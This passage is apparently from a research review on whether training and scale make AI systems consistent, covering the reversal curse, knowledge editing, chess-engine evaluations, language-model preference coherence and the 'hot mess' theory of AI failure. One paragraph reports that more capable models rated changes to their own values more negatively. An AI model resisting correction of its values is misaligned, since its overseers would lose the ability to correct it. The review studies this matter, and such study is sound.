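where V(s) and V(s′) are the two estimates, r is any reward received in between, and γ is a discount on later rewards. With no reward yet and γ equal to 1, δ is −0.3. If the program corrects a tenth of the error, it lowers its first estimate to 0.77. The average of δ over everything that could happen next is called the Bellman error, and it measures how far the program's estimates are from fitting together.

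This consistency is useful only because the game's final result is used as a reward. Otherwise a program could value every position at 0.5, and the method would measure no error. The method also penalizes only inconsistencies between the values of successive positions, not between the values of a position and the same position on a rotated board.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2016, penalizes a much wider range of inconsistencies. It gives probabilities to mathematical statements, including many that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. Simple programs called traders buy and sell these shares, and they can make a Dutch book, or guaranteed profit, against incoherent prices. If a statement is priced at $0.70 and its negation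 at $0.60, for example, a trader can sell both shares for $1.30 and pay out only $1. Each day the algorithm sets prices at which the traders' combined bets can't make a profit, and traders that have made money have more influence on the prices.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profits from their algorithm's prices while risking a limited amount. The prices therefore approach a coherent probability distribution in the limit, but on any particular day they can still be incoherent in ways that no influential trader has found. The proof shows that this kind of penalty can work, but the algorithm is far too slow for practical use, so it does not describe how language models learn.

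Competition can have a similar effect on agents. *Agency and Coherence*, an online essay, starts from Yudkowsky's remark that training an agent out of wasteful trades makes its parts consistent with each other, so the whole becomes roughly coherent even though no internal mechanism enforces this. The essay adds that coherent rivals look for an agent's inconsistencies and exploit them, whereas an inanimate environment exposes them only by chance. Most machine-learning models train without such rivals, so the essay argues that the pressure on them should be weaker, though it could add up over enough training.

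### Facts learned in one direction

If this view is right, contradictions should survive wherever training scores one answer but not another that follows from it. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported what looks like a clear case, the reversal curse. They trained language models on facts about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey through Time'", and the models often couldn't name the director when given only the film's title. Such a failure is an inconsistency only if the original fact answers the reversed question. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of an "A is B" sentence doesn't always produce a valid inference.

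Ordinary next-token prediction explains the failure well. In the sentence about Barrington, the loss rewards the model for predicting the film from the name, but never for predicting the name from the film. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested this explanation in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. They trained models on many facts in both directions, so that the models could learn that the relations were reversible, and on other facts in only one direction. When asked about those other facts in the reverse direction, models trained by next-token prediction answered almost no questions correctly. Models that also had to fill in hidden parts of each sentence scored between 16.7% and 100%, depending on the data and the training method.

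The researchers then repeated the training but never hid the first name in the sentence, so the models never had to predict it from what followed. Accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they could run this test. Even in the models that succeeded, the internal representations of a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a simple linear classifier couldn't tell such a pair from certain pairs of different facts. The models seem to have stored them as two separate facts, though the classifier could have failed to detect a more complicated link.

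Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* that models can learn the logic of a relation and still fail when the order of the names changes. They trained small models from scratch on invented families. After seeing only "A is the father of B" for a new pair, the best models answered "Who is the son of A?" with B more than 95% of the time. Answering this requires the inverse relation, but A still comes before B. When A came after B, performance dropped sharply.

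With enough two-way examples, the models could also apply the relation to names not seen in training, as long as the prompt stated the original fact. This ability appeared suddenly once the training set passed about 2,000 families for sentence completion and about 20,000 for questions. Varied wording also helped. With 10,000 families, models completed 13.5% of the inverse relations correctly when they saw each family in a single paragraph, and 95% when they saw ten differently worded versions. Training therefore spread consistency to new people, but much less to a new word order.

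Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, came closer to an exception to this view. They fine-tuned a model with a billion parameters on 100 invented couples. It learned, for example, that the name of Alice's husband is Bob, that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice, and that the name of Bob is Bob. It never saw the answer to "The wife of Bob is?", but it answered about half of such questions correctly. When trained only on the husbands' names, it answered almost none correctly.

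The researchers proved why this kind of data helps in a simplified one-layer model. Many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, and gradient descent tends toward the simplest, meaning the one whose main weight matrix has the smallest nuclear norm. With the added statements, that setting also contains the reversed facts. The full-size model was less reliable. It sometimes learned to repeat the name in the question, answering that Bob's wife was Bob, and its accuracy was close to 100% for names one token long but about 10% for names of three tokens. When the researchers used the plainer statement "The name of Alice is Alice" instead, the model never learned the reversed facts.

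Both 2026 studies that trained on masked text or added statements fit the same pattern. Training must at some point require the model to give the first person as an answer, but it doesn't have to include the exact test question.

### Edits that don't reach their implications

Knowledge editing, which changes selected weights so that a model gives a new answer to one factual question, offers a similar test. In an example from *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026), an edit changes the model's answer about who is president of the United States from Biden to Trump. Its answer about the First Lady should then change, while its answers about the country's capital and currency should stay the same.

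Roi Cohen and colleagues published RippleEdits, a benchmark for these ripple effects, in 2024. *SUIT* (2025) used it to test three editing methods, including its own, on 100 edits to facts about well-known subjects.

| What the question requires | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact, with another name for its subject | 13.1% | 100% | 100% |
| A further fact about the new answer | 25.6% | 48.2% | 49.7% |
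| A fact that follows logically from the edit | 18.8% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| The edited fact, reached from a different subject | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the presidential example, the second row might ask where the president was born, and the last might ask who is president of the country that contains Chicago. The two newer methods extended the edit perfectly to another name for the same subject, but mostly failed to extend it to its logical consequences. *ChainEdit* (2025) also describes these consequences as the hardest category.

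Model editing provides weaker evidence than the reversal curse because it isn't ordinary training. Editing methods make small, targeted changes and try to preserve everything else the model has learned, which may include the implications of the old fact. Researchers have responded by making the new fact's implications part of the objective. *PropMEND* (2025) trains a second network to produce edits that spread to related facts, and *Revisiting Ripple Effects* uses logical rules to list the facts that should change together with the edited one. In both cases, the developers decide which implications the edit should carry over to.

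### Chess positions with the same value

Chess engines are a useful test because they play far better than any human and the rules determine when two positions must have the same value. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) examined Leela Chess Zero, an engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board does not change the position's value. Leela's evaluation still changed by more than 0.05, on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), for 20.2% of 200,000 such positions. Most of the differences were small, and only 0.09% exceeded 0.5.

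The engine was far more consistent when the researchers swapped the two players' positions, with its evaluation changing by more than 0.05 in only 0.4% of cases. This is probably because Leela represents the board from the viewpoint of the player to move, so the network receives almost identical inputs for the two versions. If so, this consistency comes from the engine's design and needs no penalty in training. The rotated positions were also artificial and of a kind that seldom occurs in real games, so training put little pressure on the network to make their values agree.

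More search made Leela more consistent without any change to its weights. When it evaluated a single position, its estimate shifted by more than 0.05 after its own recommended move in 53.9% of cases, compared with 6.5% when it searched 3,200 positions. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes similar findings from later work on another engine, Stockfish. One group found inconsistencies at a shallow search depth, and another showed that Stockfish became much more consistent with deeper search. For each position, the second group found a depth beyond which the differences disappeared. Search therefore removes inconsistencies that training has left, but the network still has them the next time it evaluates the position without searching.

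Hu and colleagues also tested six language models from late 2025. They rotated 500 pawnless positions and counted a pair of evaluations as consistent if they differed by no more than the value of three pawns. The best model was consistent on 10.6% of pairs. The models often rejected the rotated position as illegal, in many cases because they saw a second king that wasn't there. When the same position appeared once in standard chess notation and once in words, they were consistent on between 54.2% and 97.4% of pairs. Five of the six ran without extended reasoning, so the results are weak evidence about today's reasoning models. The failures also seem to come partly from misreading the board rather than from making conflicting judgments about it.

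The best evidence on how training shapes Leela's consistency comes from a more recent analysis, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025). It studied two outputs of Leela's network, one that proposes moves and one that estimates the game's result. Training fits the second output to the results of games and doesn't explicitly require a position's value to match the values of the positions that follow, yet they matched fairly well. On one set of 8,648 puzzles, the network gave the player to move an average 21.6% chance of winning. The average over the next positions, weighted by the network's own move probabilities, was 23.0%. The gap was larger for draws, at 6.2 percentage points. This resembles the two rain forecasts, where fitting both answers to the same outcomes was enough to bring them close together.

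In all of these puzzles, the network found the right move at an intermediate stage of its computation and then proposed a different one. In 97.0% of them, its estimate of the result was better after the right move than after the move it chose. The conflict is between outputs for different positions, because the network produces the better estimate only once the right move has been played. Leela's training should still discourage the mistake, since it teaches the network to propose the moves that search favors. When the researchers ran that search on the puzzles, it put 93.1% of its weight on the right move on average. They conclude that these positions most likely never occurred in training, and that training would have pushed the network toward the right move if they had.

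### What counts as penalized

The main objection to this view is that networks generalize. The same weights produce many answers, so penalizing one answer can correct others that training never scored. Proponents of the view therefore need to define which inconsistencies count as penalized.

The view is false if "penalizes" covers only the exact questions that appeared in training. Zhu and colleagues' models applied family relations to people they had never seen, and the edits in *SUIT* carried over to other names for the same subject. If the word covers everything training affected, no evidence could disprove the view, because the only sign that a penalty had reached an answer would be that the answer was consistent.

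This view is testable only if one specifies in advance which questions count as the same kind. For example, one could define a kind by the relation and the order of the names, but not by the names themselves, and say that training penalizes an inconsistency if it scores answers to both kinds of question against the same facts. This version predicts Coda-Forno and colleagues' result, in which models that never had to predict the first name scored 0% on the reversed questions. It also fits the contrast Zhu and colleagues found between new people and a new word order.

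The result from Ma and colleagues is harder to classify. "The wife of Bob is?" resembles the training question "The wife of Alice's husband is?", and both have the answer Alice. A defender of the view could call them the same kind of question, but deciding this after seeing the result would make the view impossible to test. The proof for the one-layer model suggests that training removes the contradiction without penalizing it, because the simplest way to fit the training data happens to be consistent.

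The claim that only penalized inconsistencies disappear is probably too strong. The evidence better fits a weaker claim, that training reliably removes the inconsistencies it penalizes, while its effect on others depends on how the model generalizes and can be hard to predict. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer each forecasting question together with its opposite, the share of large conflicts between the two answers fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the share between answers to differently worded versions of a question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. They changed the instructions given to a 2023 model, not its training, but the result shows that an improvement in one kind of consistency need not extend to another.

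## The view that consistency comes with scale

Larger language models might lose many of their contradictions by learning more, without detecting them or being trained to remove them. The main evidence comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who compared the preferences of 18 open-weight models and 5 proprietary ones. The models chose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating Earth.

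### Fewer cycles in more capable models

A list of 500 outcomes contains 124,750 pairs, so the researchers tested only about 9,000 of them. A program picked the pairs, favouring outcomes that seemed close in value or had rarely come up. The models answered each question 20 times, ten times with the outcomes in each order.

Because a model's answers to the same question can vary, the researchers described its preferences with a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome o as a number drawn afresh for each choice from a bell curve with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). The probability of choosing x over y is then

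P(x ≻ y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If a parrot has a mean of 1, a bicycle a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), and the parrot should win 84% of the time.

The means put all the outcomes in a single order, so the formula fits badly if a model's preferences contain many cycles. The researchers tested the formula on pairs they had left out of the fitting. The formula was more accurate for models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects (correlation 0.76).

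They also drew random sets of three outcomes and counted how often the preferences among them formed a cycle. They report that this happened less than 1% of the time in the largest models. Coin flips would produce a cycle 25% of the time. Three outcomes form three pairs, and each pair can go either way, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 equally likely results. Two of these are cycles, one in each direction.

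The version that Mazeika and colleagues presented at the 2025 NeurIPS conference adds a simulated model that answers at random. The fitted utilities predicted its choices on the left-out pairs 50.3% of the time, compared with 92.0% for GPT-4o. The new figures for cycles are harder to interpret. They are logarithms of the cycle probability, −0.484 for the random model and −1.61 for GPT-4o, but the paper doesn't give the base. In base 10, the probabilities are about 33% and 2.5%, which are higher than the 25% expected from coin flips and the figure of less than 1%, respectively. With natural logarithms, both would be higher still.

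GPT-4o is clearly much more consistent than chance, but its exact rate of cycles is uncertain. Since 500 outcomes contain 20.7 million sets of three, even a 1% rate would mean about 207,000 cycles. Other researchers have tested more directly whether a single ordering fits all of a model's choices.

### Gambles, free choices and future values

Preferences without cycles can still violate expected utility theory, so Mazeika and colleagues also tested models on lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. The gap between a lottery's utility and the expected utility of its outcomes shrank as models' MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.87. The trend was weaker, at −0.68, when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself. For example, its utility for a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 should match the average of its utilities for each possible Democratic winner,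 weighted by how likely it thinks each one is.

In another test, models answered open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The utilities therefore predict more than choices between two given options, although the models still often named something else.

More capable models were also more opposed to having their values changed. The researchers described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and checked whether the model disliked the reversal more when the outcomes were further apart in utility. This tendency grew with MMLU scores. The realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues similarly protects its present utility function. Such opposition could make self-repair less likely as preferences become more coherent. But the models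 only rated descriptions, and Mazeika and colleagues say the results don't show that present models actively resist changes to their values.

One of their results fits the view less well, because greater capability seems to have brought models closer to a human inconsistency. When asked to choose between $1,000 now and another sum up to 60 months later, more capable models made choices closer to hyperbolic discounting, which is common in people. The researchers stress that hyperbolic discounting gives considerable weight to the distant future, but it is also a well-known source of inconsistency. For example, an agent that divides the value of a payment t months away by 1 + 0.1t prefers $1,000 now to $1,050 in a month, which is worth only $955 to it. It also prefers $1,050 in 25 months to $1,000 in 24 months, because these are worth $300 and $294. But after two years it will change its mind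 and take the $1,000. An agent that discounts by the same percentage every month never reverses itself like this.

### Choosing tasks and portfolios

A model can answer a survey without having to act on its answers, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. Some choices were between questions from Quora, and others were between work assignments from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of occupational tasks. On the Quora questions, more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer preference cycles (the correlation between a general capability index and the logarithm of the cycle rate was −0.67).

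Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives don't easily explain some of these preferences. In a third experiment, models chose between a short version of a task and one twice as long. They chose the short version more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work, such as writing metaphors, even when both kinds of work required equally long output. The difference was larger in more capable models. Nearly all the models also preferred abstract questions, similar to what they wrote when free to choose a topic, to questions from real users. Developers have little reason to reward either preference. If Wang and colleagues are right, models can develop stable preferences that training didn't specifically reward.

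In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models, all without extended reasoning, choose between pairs of investment portfolios. Each portfolio was described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. The researchers checked whether a model that chose portfolio A over B and B over C also chose A over C. Their text reports scores from 0.957 to 1.000 on this transitivity test, though their table lists Claude 4.5 Haiku at 0.857. Random choices would score 0.5. High scores are easier to reach here than with kayaks and asteroids, because a model that applies any fixed formula to each portfolio's two numbers will never produce a cycle.

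A harder test added a third portfolio that was worse than both others. Adding it shouldn't change the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other, a condition economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. (This is different from the independence axiom of expected utility.) The table compares models from the same family, where a score of 1 means perfect consistency.

| Smaller model → larger model | Transitivity | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
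|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B → 70B | 0.994 → 1.000 | 0.920 → 0.763 |
| Qwen 3 8B → 14B | 0.957 → 0.983 | 0.644 → 0.322 |
| GPT-4o mini → GPT-4o | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.586 → 0.301 |

Transitivity rose or stayed at its maximum in all three families, while independence fell. Part of the fall may come from the scoring, which penalizes the same proportional change more heavily in a model with stronger preferences. The larger Llama and Qwen models responded more strongly to differences in return, but GPT-4o responded less strongly than GPT-4o mini. One kind of consistency can therefore improve as models get larger while another declines. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' ranking of portfolios is relatively stable but the strength of their preferences isn't.

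### Belief updates in base models

All these studies concern preferences, and mostly those of models that had been through post-training. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested base models instead, from five families and with up to about 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights). Bayes' theorem determines how evidence x should change the odds between two possibilities c₁ and c₂:

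log [P(c₁|x) / P(c₂|x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)] = log [P(x|c₁) / P(x|c₂)].

The left side is the change in the model's odds, and the right side is the change its own probabilities imply. Suppose someone is about to name a favourite author and, according to the model's probabilities, a fan of Jane Austen is three times as likely as a fan of Shakespeare to say that they like social observers. If the person says so, the model's odds of Austen over Shakespeare should triple.

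The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two sides, calculated over 6,460 cases for each model. It rose almost in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters, with a correlation of 0.906. In the Llama 3 family, for example, it was 0.658 for a model with 1.2 billion parameters and 0.739 for one with 8 billion. Post-training can't explain the increase, because none of the models had been post-trained.

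A model can have a high coefficient even if its updates are the wrong size. A model that always moved exactly half as far as it should on the logarithmic scale would still score a perfect 1. All the models updated too little. For the larger Llama model, evidence that should have tripled the odds typically multiplied them by about 1.65. The gap generally narrowed as models grew, but remained large.

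Fluri and colleagues had found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Their measure was based on the size of the errors, and Imran and colleagues suspect that it penalized models for more confident predictions. If so, the two results may be compatible, because larger models could update in better proportion to the evidence and still make errors of a similar size.

### Where the consistency could come from

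Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar utilities, and suggest that this is because they learn from much the same pretraining data. That data could also explain their consistency, even if training doesn't penalize inconsistency. If most texts treat a fall in poverty as better than an asteroid impact, and $500,000 as better than $10, a model that learns those texts well will rank the outcomes the same way.

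However, a model that imitates people can still have cyclic preferences. Suppose three people rank a parrot, a bicycle and a holiday. The first person's order is parrot, bicycle, holiday; the second's is bicycle, holiday, parrot; and the third's is holiday, parrot, bicycle. Two of the three prefer the parrot to the bicycle, two prefer the bicycle to the holiday, and two prefer the holiday to the parrot. A model that always gave the majority's answer would have a preference cycle, even though none of the three people has one. The explanation works best for outcomes that people broadly agree about, and the list of 500 contains many of these. Under this explanation, small models may produce more cycles partly because they misread the descriptions and answer more randomly.

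Better knowledge of the world could also reduce contradictions. Imran and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn internally coherent models of the world. As with the two rain forecasts in the previous section, training would only need to penalize errors, not disagreement. This could explain more consistent beliefs, and more consistent choices between lotteries whose odds the model has to work out. It doesn't so easily explain more consistent preferences between a parrot and a bicycle, because there is no fact about which is better. Training a model for longer should also improve its knowledge, but the coefficient didn't rise significantly with more training steps in four models from the Pythia family, which fits this explanation poorly.

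A third possibility is that models learn consistent characters from human text. Writers and the characters they invent have fairly stable tastes, so a model predicts a text better if it infers who is speaking and continues in the same character. Pretraining penalizes breaks in character within a text, but not differences between separate conversations. If post-training teaches the model to play one character, the assistant, in every conversation, the assistant's preferences could agree across conversations even if nobody had penalized disagreement between them.

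Mazeika and colleagues provide some indirect support for this. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various American politicians and compared the resulting utilities. The simulated Bernie Sanders's utilities had a correlation of 0.98 with the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's, but only 0.13 with the simulated Donald Trump's. The same weights can therefore produce very different sets of preferences, which suggests that a coherent set belongs to the character more than to the network. Wang and colleagues raise a difficulty, since a character trained to be a helpful assistant shouldn't avoid tedious work. The assistant may have kept a human dislike of tedium from pretraining, but Wang and colleagues had no base models to check this.

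All three explanations rely on training pressure, so the disagreement with the previous section's view is about how far the effects of that pressure reach. Consistency should extend to many choices that training never scored if it comes from shared data, knowledge or character, but not if training removes only the inconsistencies it penalizes.

### Whether forced choices create the preferences

Critics argue that forcing a model to reply "A" or "B" could create the preferences the method claims to find, since even someone who thinks a question makes no sense may pick an answer when told to. A good reply to the charge that the preferences are noise is that arbitrary answers would not form an ordering that predicts new choices. The fitted utilities correctly predicted most of the GPT-4o choices left out of the fitting, while the random model's left-out choices were unpredictable.

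Consistent answers don't show that the model understood the question as the researchers did. Mazeika and colleagues inferred from GPT-4o's answers that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The options described people being saved from a terminal illness. A model could treat them as two pieces of news and pick the better one, without assuming that the people in the other option would die. One critic reran part of the experiment with options that stated what happened to both groups, and the preferences between nationalities became much weaker.

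Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in the NeurIPS version of their paper. An outcome's utility depends on what the model already assumes about the world, so a model that assumes cancer has been cured may place little value on hearing that it has. If a model's trade-offs change when the prompt spells out what the researchers meant, its answers are inconsistent, but counting cycles under one wording cannot reveal this. The researchers varied the language, punctuation, phrasing and labels for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and the utilities stayed highly correlated, but these changes were smaller than the critic's.

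The order of the options can also outweigh their content. Mazeika and colleagues reply that models often use order to express indifference. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever came first. It always took the money when they raised the sum to $10,000, and always took the car when they lowered the sum to $1,000. Buchanan and Foster similarly found that several models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet, almost always picked the same label when two portfolios were identical, but that their choices reflected the difference when one portfolio was clearly better.

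Indifference can't explain every case. On the GDPval tasks, Wang and colleagues estimated that Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by 257 to 1 when choosing between two equally attractive tasks. The model would choose the task listed second more than half the time only if it preferred that task by more than 257 to 1.

Such biases also affect the trend with capability. Wang and colleagues compared each pair once, in random order. A model that always took the first option would therefore choose between tasks at random, and a quarter of its sets of three would be cycles. Models with less position bias would have fewer cycles for that reason alone. When the researchers excluded the most biased models, the correlation between capability and cycles on the Quora questions weakened from −0.67 to −0.60. On GDPval it was only −0.25, which could easily be chance. The researchers prefer the results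 for all 20 models because cycles are incoherent whatever causes them. That is reasonable for judging behaviour, but the filtered results are better evidence on whether more capable models have more consistent values.

Averaging over both orders removes most of the bias, and Mazeika and colleagues defend it because it makes the fitted utilities better at predicting choices left out of the fitting. This is evidence of a ranking underneath the bias. But averaging can also hide the bias. If a model picks the parrot every time it comes first and 20% of the time it comes second, the average is 60%, which looks like a mild preference for the parrot even though the order largely decides the answer a user gets from asking once.

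### Size, capability and post-training

Mazeika and colleagues mostly plot their results against MMLU scores, which measure capability more than size. They rank a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters above a Llama 2 model with 13 billion. Better data or training could explain that ranking, and might also explain the fall in cycles.

Post-training is a particular problem because their list contains only chat models, and a strong, consistent reward can remove a base model's cycles. Later and more capable models may have had more or better training of this kind. In Wang and colleagues' data, cycles on the Quora questions correlated about as strongly with a model's release date (−0.69) as with its capability (−0.67), so anything developers improved over those years could have contributed.

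Extended reasoning is one such improvement. On the Quora questions, the models that used it had an average position bias of 94 points, compared with 230 for the others. On GDPval the averages were 101 and 417. On this scale, 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model consider both options more fully. If so, some of the apparent effect of scale comes from how much a model writes before it chooses.

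The strongest evidence that size itself matters is therefore Imran and colleagues' result for base models, which concerns beliefs. Studies of preferences show that more capable chat models usually have fewer cycles, but they can't separate the effect of size from that of post-training.

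## The view that more capable systems fail less consistently

The machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed in an essay that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, and called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. His first example is humans, who are apparently the smartest creatures on Earth yet pursue shifting and conflicting goals. He also observed that when language models do something unexpected, their behaviour tends to depend on small details such as the wording of the prompt or the random seed, and they are almost never pursuing some other goal.

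### Ranking intelligence and coherence

Sohl-Dickstein tested the theory with the help of 14 scientists he knew. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then sorted the whole list by intelligence, and six others sorted it by coherence. Nobody sorted it by both, and he didn't tell them his hypothesis. Within each category, the entities that one group ranked as more intelligent tended to be the ones the other group ranked as less coherent.

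These are opinions, and the people who ranked coherence disagreed widely. They were asked to judge both how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. One commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an online critique of later work on the theory, objects that this mixes different ideas. A person with many unrelated interests fits no simple utility function, but may pursue each interest well.

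Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges that people may rank intelligent entities as less coherent only because their plans are harder to understand. He adds that the trend could reverse if sufficiently intelligent systems examined their own behaviour and made themselves more coherent. He suggests watching for intelligence and coherence to start rising together, as a warning that such systems might competently pursue goals nobody intended.

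### Dividing error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a team that included Sohl-Dickstein, replaced the rankings with a measurement. They gave a model the same task many times and divided its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance from the model's average answer to the correct one, and variance is the average squared distance of its individual answers from that average. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that answers 12 half the time and 14 the other half averages 13, so its squared bias is 9, its variance is 1 and its mean squared error is 10. A model that alternates between 6 and 16 averages 11, so its squared bias is 1 and its variance is 25.

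Error-incoherence is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 means it has no consistent mistake. The value is 0.10 for the first model and 0.96 for the second.

Multiple-choice answers aren't numbers, so Hägele and colleagues used a version based on probabilities. Let *y* put all its probability on the correct option, let *f* be the model's probabilities on one attempt, and let *f̄* be the geometric mean of *f* over all attempts, rescaled to add up to one. The average logarithmic loss is then

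KL(y ‖ f̄) + average of KL(f̄ ‖ f),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The first term takes the place of squared bias and the second is the variance.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues ran their main tests on Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released by 2025. The tasks included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), software repairs and questions about AI safety. They sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned about them, or by how many actions the models took. In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions.

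Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. The researchers split the attempts at each question at the median length. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher among the longer attempts. This controls for the question but doesn't establish that longer reasoning causes the variation. One critic suggests that a long argument can plausibly support more of the available options than a short one. A model may also write more because it is already undecided.

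The results for model size are weaker. Hägele and colleagues grouped questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. As the models grew, error-incoherence fell on the easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, a trend the researchers call noisy. The Gemma 3 family showed a similar rise on the hardest questions, but Llama 3 did not.

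Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function. As the networks got larger, they ended closer to that point, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. However, the networks always chose the most likely next token, so the variance here comes from different starting points, not from repeated attempts at the same problem.

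### Reasoning budgets and averaging

Users can set a reasoning budget, which controls how much a model may write before it answers. On GPQA, larger budgets slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model tested except Sonnet 4. This reduction was much smaller than the difference in error-incoherence between a model's shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The researchers suspect that a larger budget gives a model more opportunity to backtrack and correct itself.

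Averaging has a more predictable effect. The team collected 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged its stated probabilities in groups of E attempts. Variance fell in proportion to 1/E, as statistical theory predicts for independent attempts, and bias stayed the same. If a model's squared bias and variance are both 0.05, averaging ten attempts cuts the variance to 0.005 and error-incoherence from 0.50 to about 0.09. But an agent often can't use this method when it acts in the world, because actions such as deleting a file can't be repeated and averaged.

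### Why a capable model might still be erratic

Hägele and colleagues give two reasons to expect erratic failures, though they did not test either. The first is that a language model is a dynamical system, meaning that its next state depends on its present one. Almost no dynamical systems are optimizers, which keep moving toward a fixed goal. Training therefore has to turn the model into an optimizer as well as give it the right goal, and the researchers see no reason why turning it into an optimizer should be easier.

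The second reason is that noise accumulates. If every step adds an independent random error with variance s², the variance after n steps is ns². If the system halves its accumulated error before each step, the variance of that error falls to a quarter each time, and the total variance never exceeds 4s²/3. Long tasks should therefore produce erratic results unless something corrects the errors along the way.

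*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* responds to the first argument by pointing out that almost no dynamical systems produce grammatical English either, yet language models do, because training searches for useful systems rather than picking one at random. A member of the "Hot Mess" team answered that this was the point, since developers have to work for every useful property. That is fair, but it leaves the argument with little predictive value, because developers are working hard to make models complete long tasks.

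The argument about noise has more support. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the factual claims in long answers and found that one unsupported claim made the next more likely to be unsupported. This effect grew with size among Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. On one benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter model's answers deteriorated faster than the smallest model's but contained far fewer unsupported claims throughout. The larger model's rate of unsupported claims rose by 153% from the start of an answer to the end, from 11% to about 28%, while the smallest model's rose by 14%, from 63% to about 72%.

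### A rising share of a falling error

Error-incoherence is similarly hard to interpret, because it measures the share of error that comes from variation, not the amount of variation. The table compares two hypothetical models.

| Model | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Stronger | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

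The stronger model has half the variance of the weaker one. Its error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, is twice as high only because its steady mistakes have declined even faster. Error-incoherence can therefore rise without a model contradicting itself more often. Chakrabarti found this pattern in Qwen3 models, counting disagreement with a stronger model over the next token as error. Between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, error-incoherence rose from 31% to 49% while both variance and steady mistakes declined.

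The online critique extends this point with the example of a model whose variance is 0.001 and whose bias is 0.000001. Nearly all of the model's error is variance, but it makes so few errors that it could still pursue a goal very effectively. The critique also objects to treating bias as a sign of a wrong goal, because the smallest networks in the optimizer experiment missed the target through lack of ability.

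A member of the team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "incoherence", while the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues say that error-incoherence has an inconsistent relationship with model intelligence, and that their most robust finding is the one about long tasks. They still consider it evidence that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of an unintended goal.

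### Measuring the same answers again

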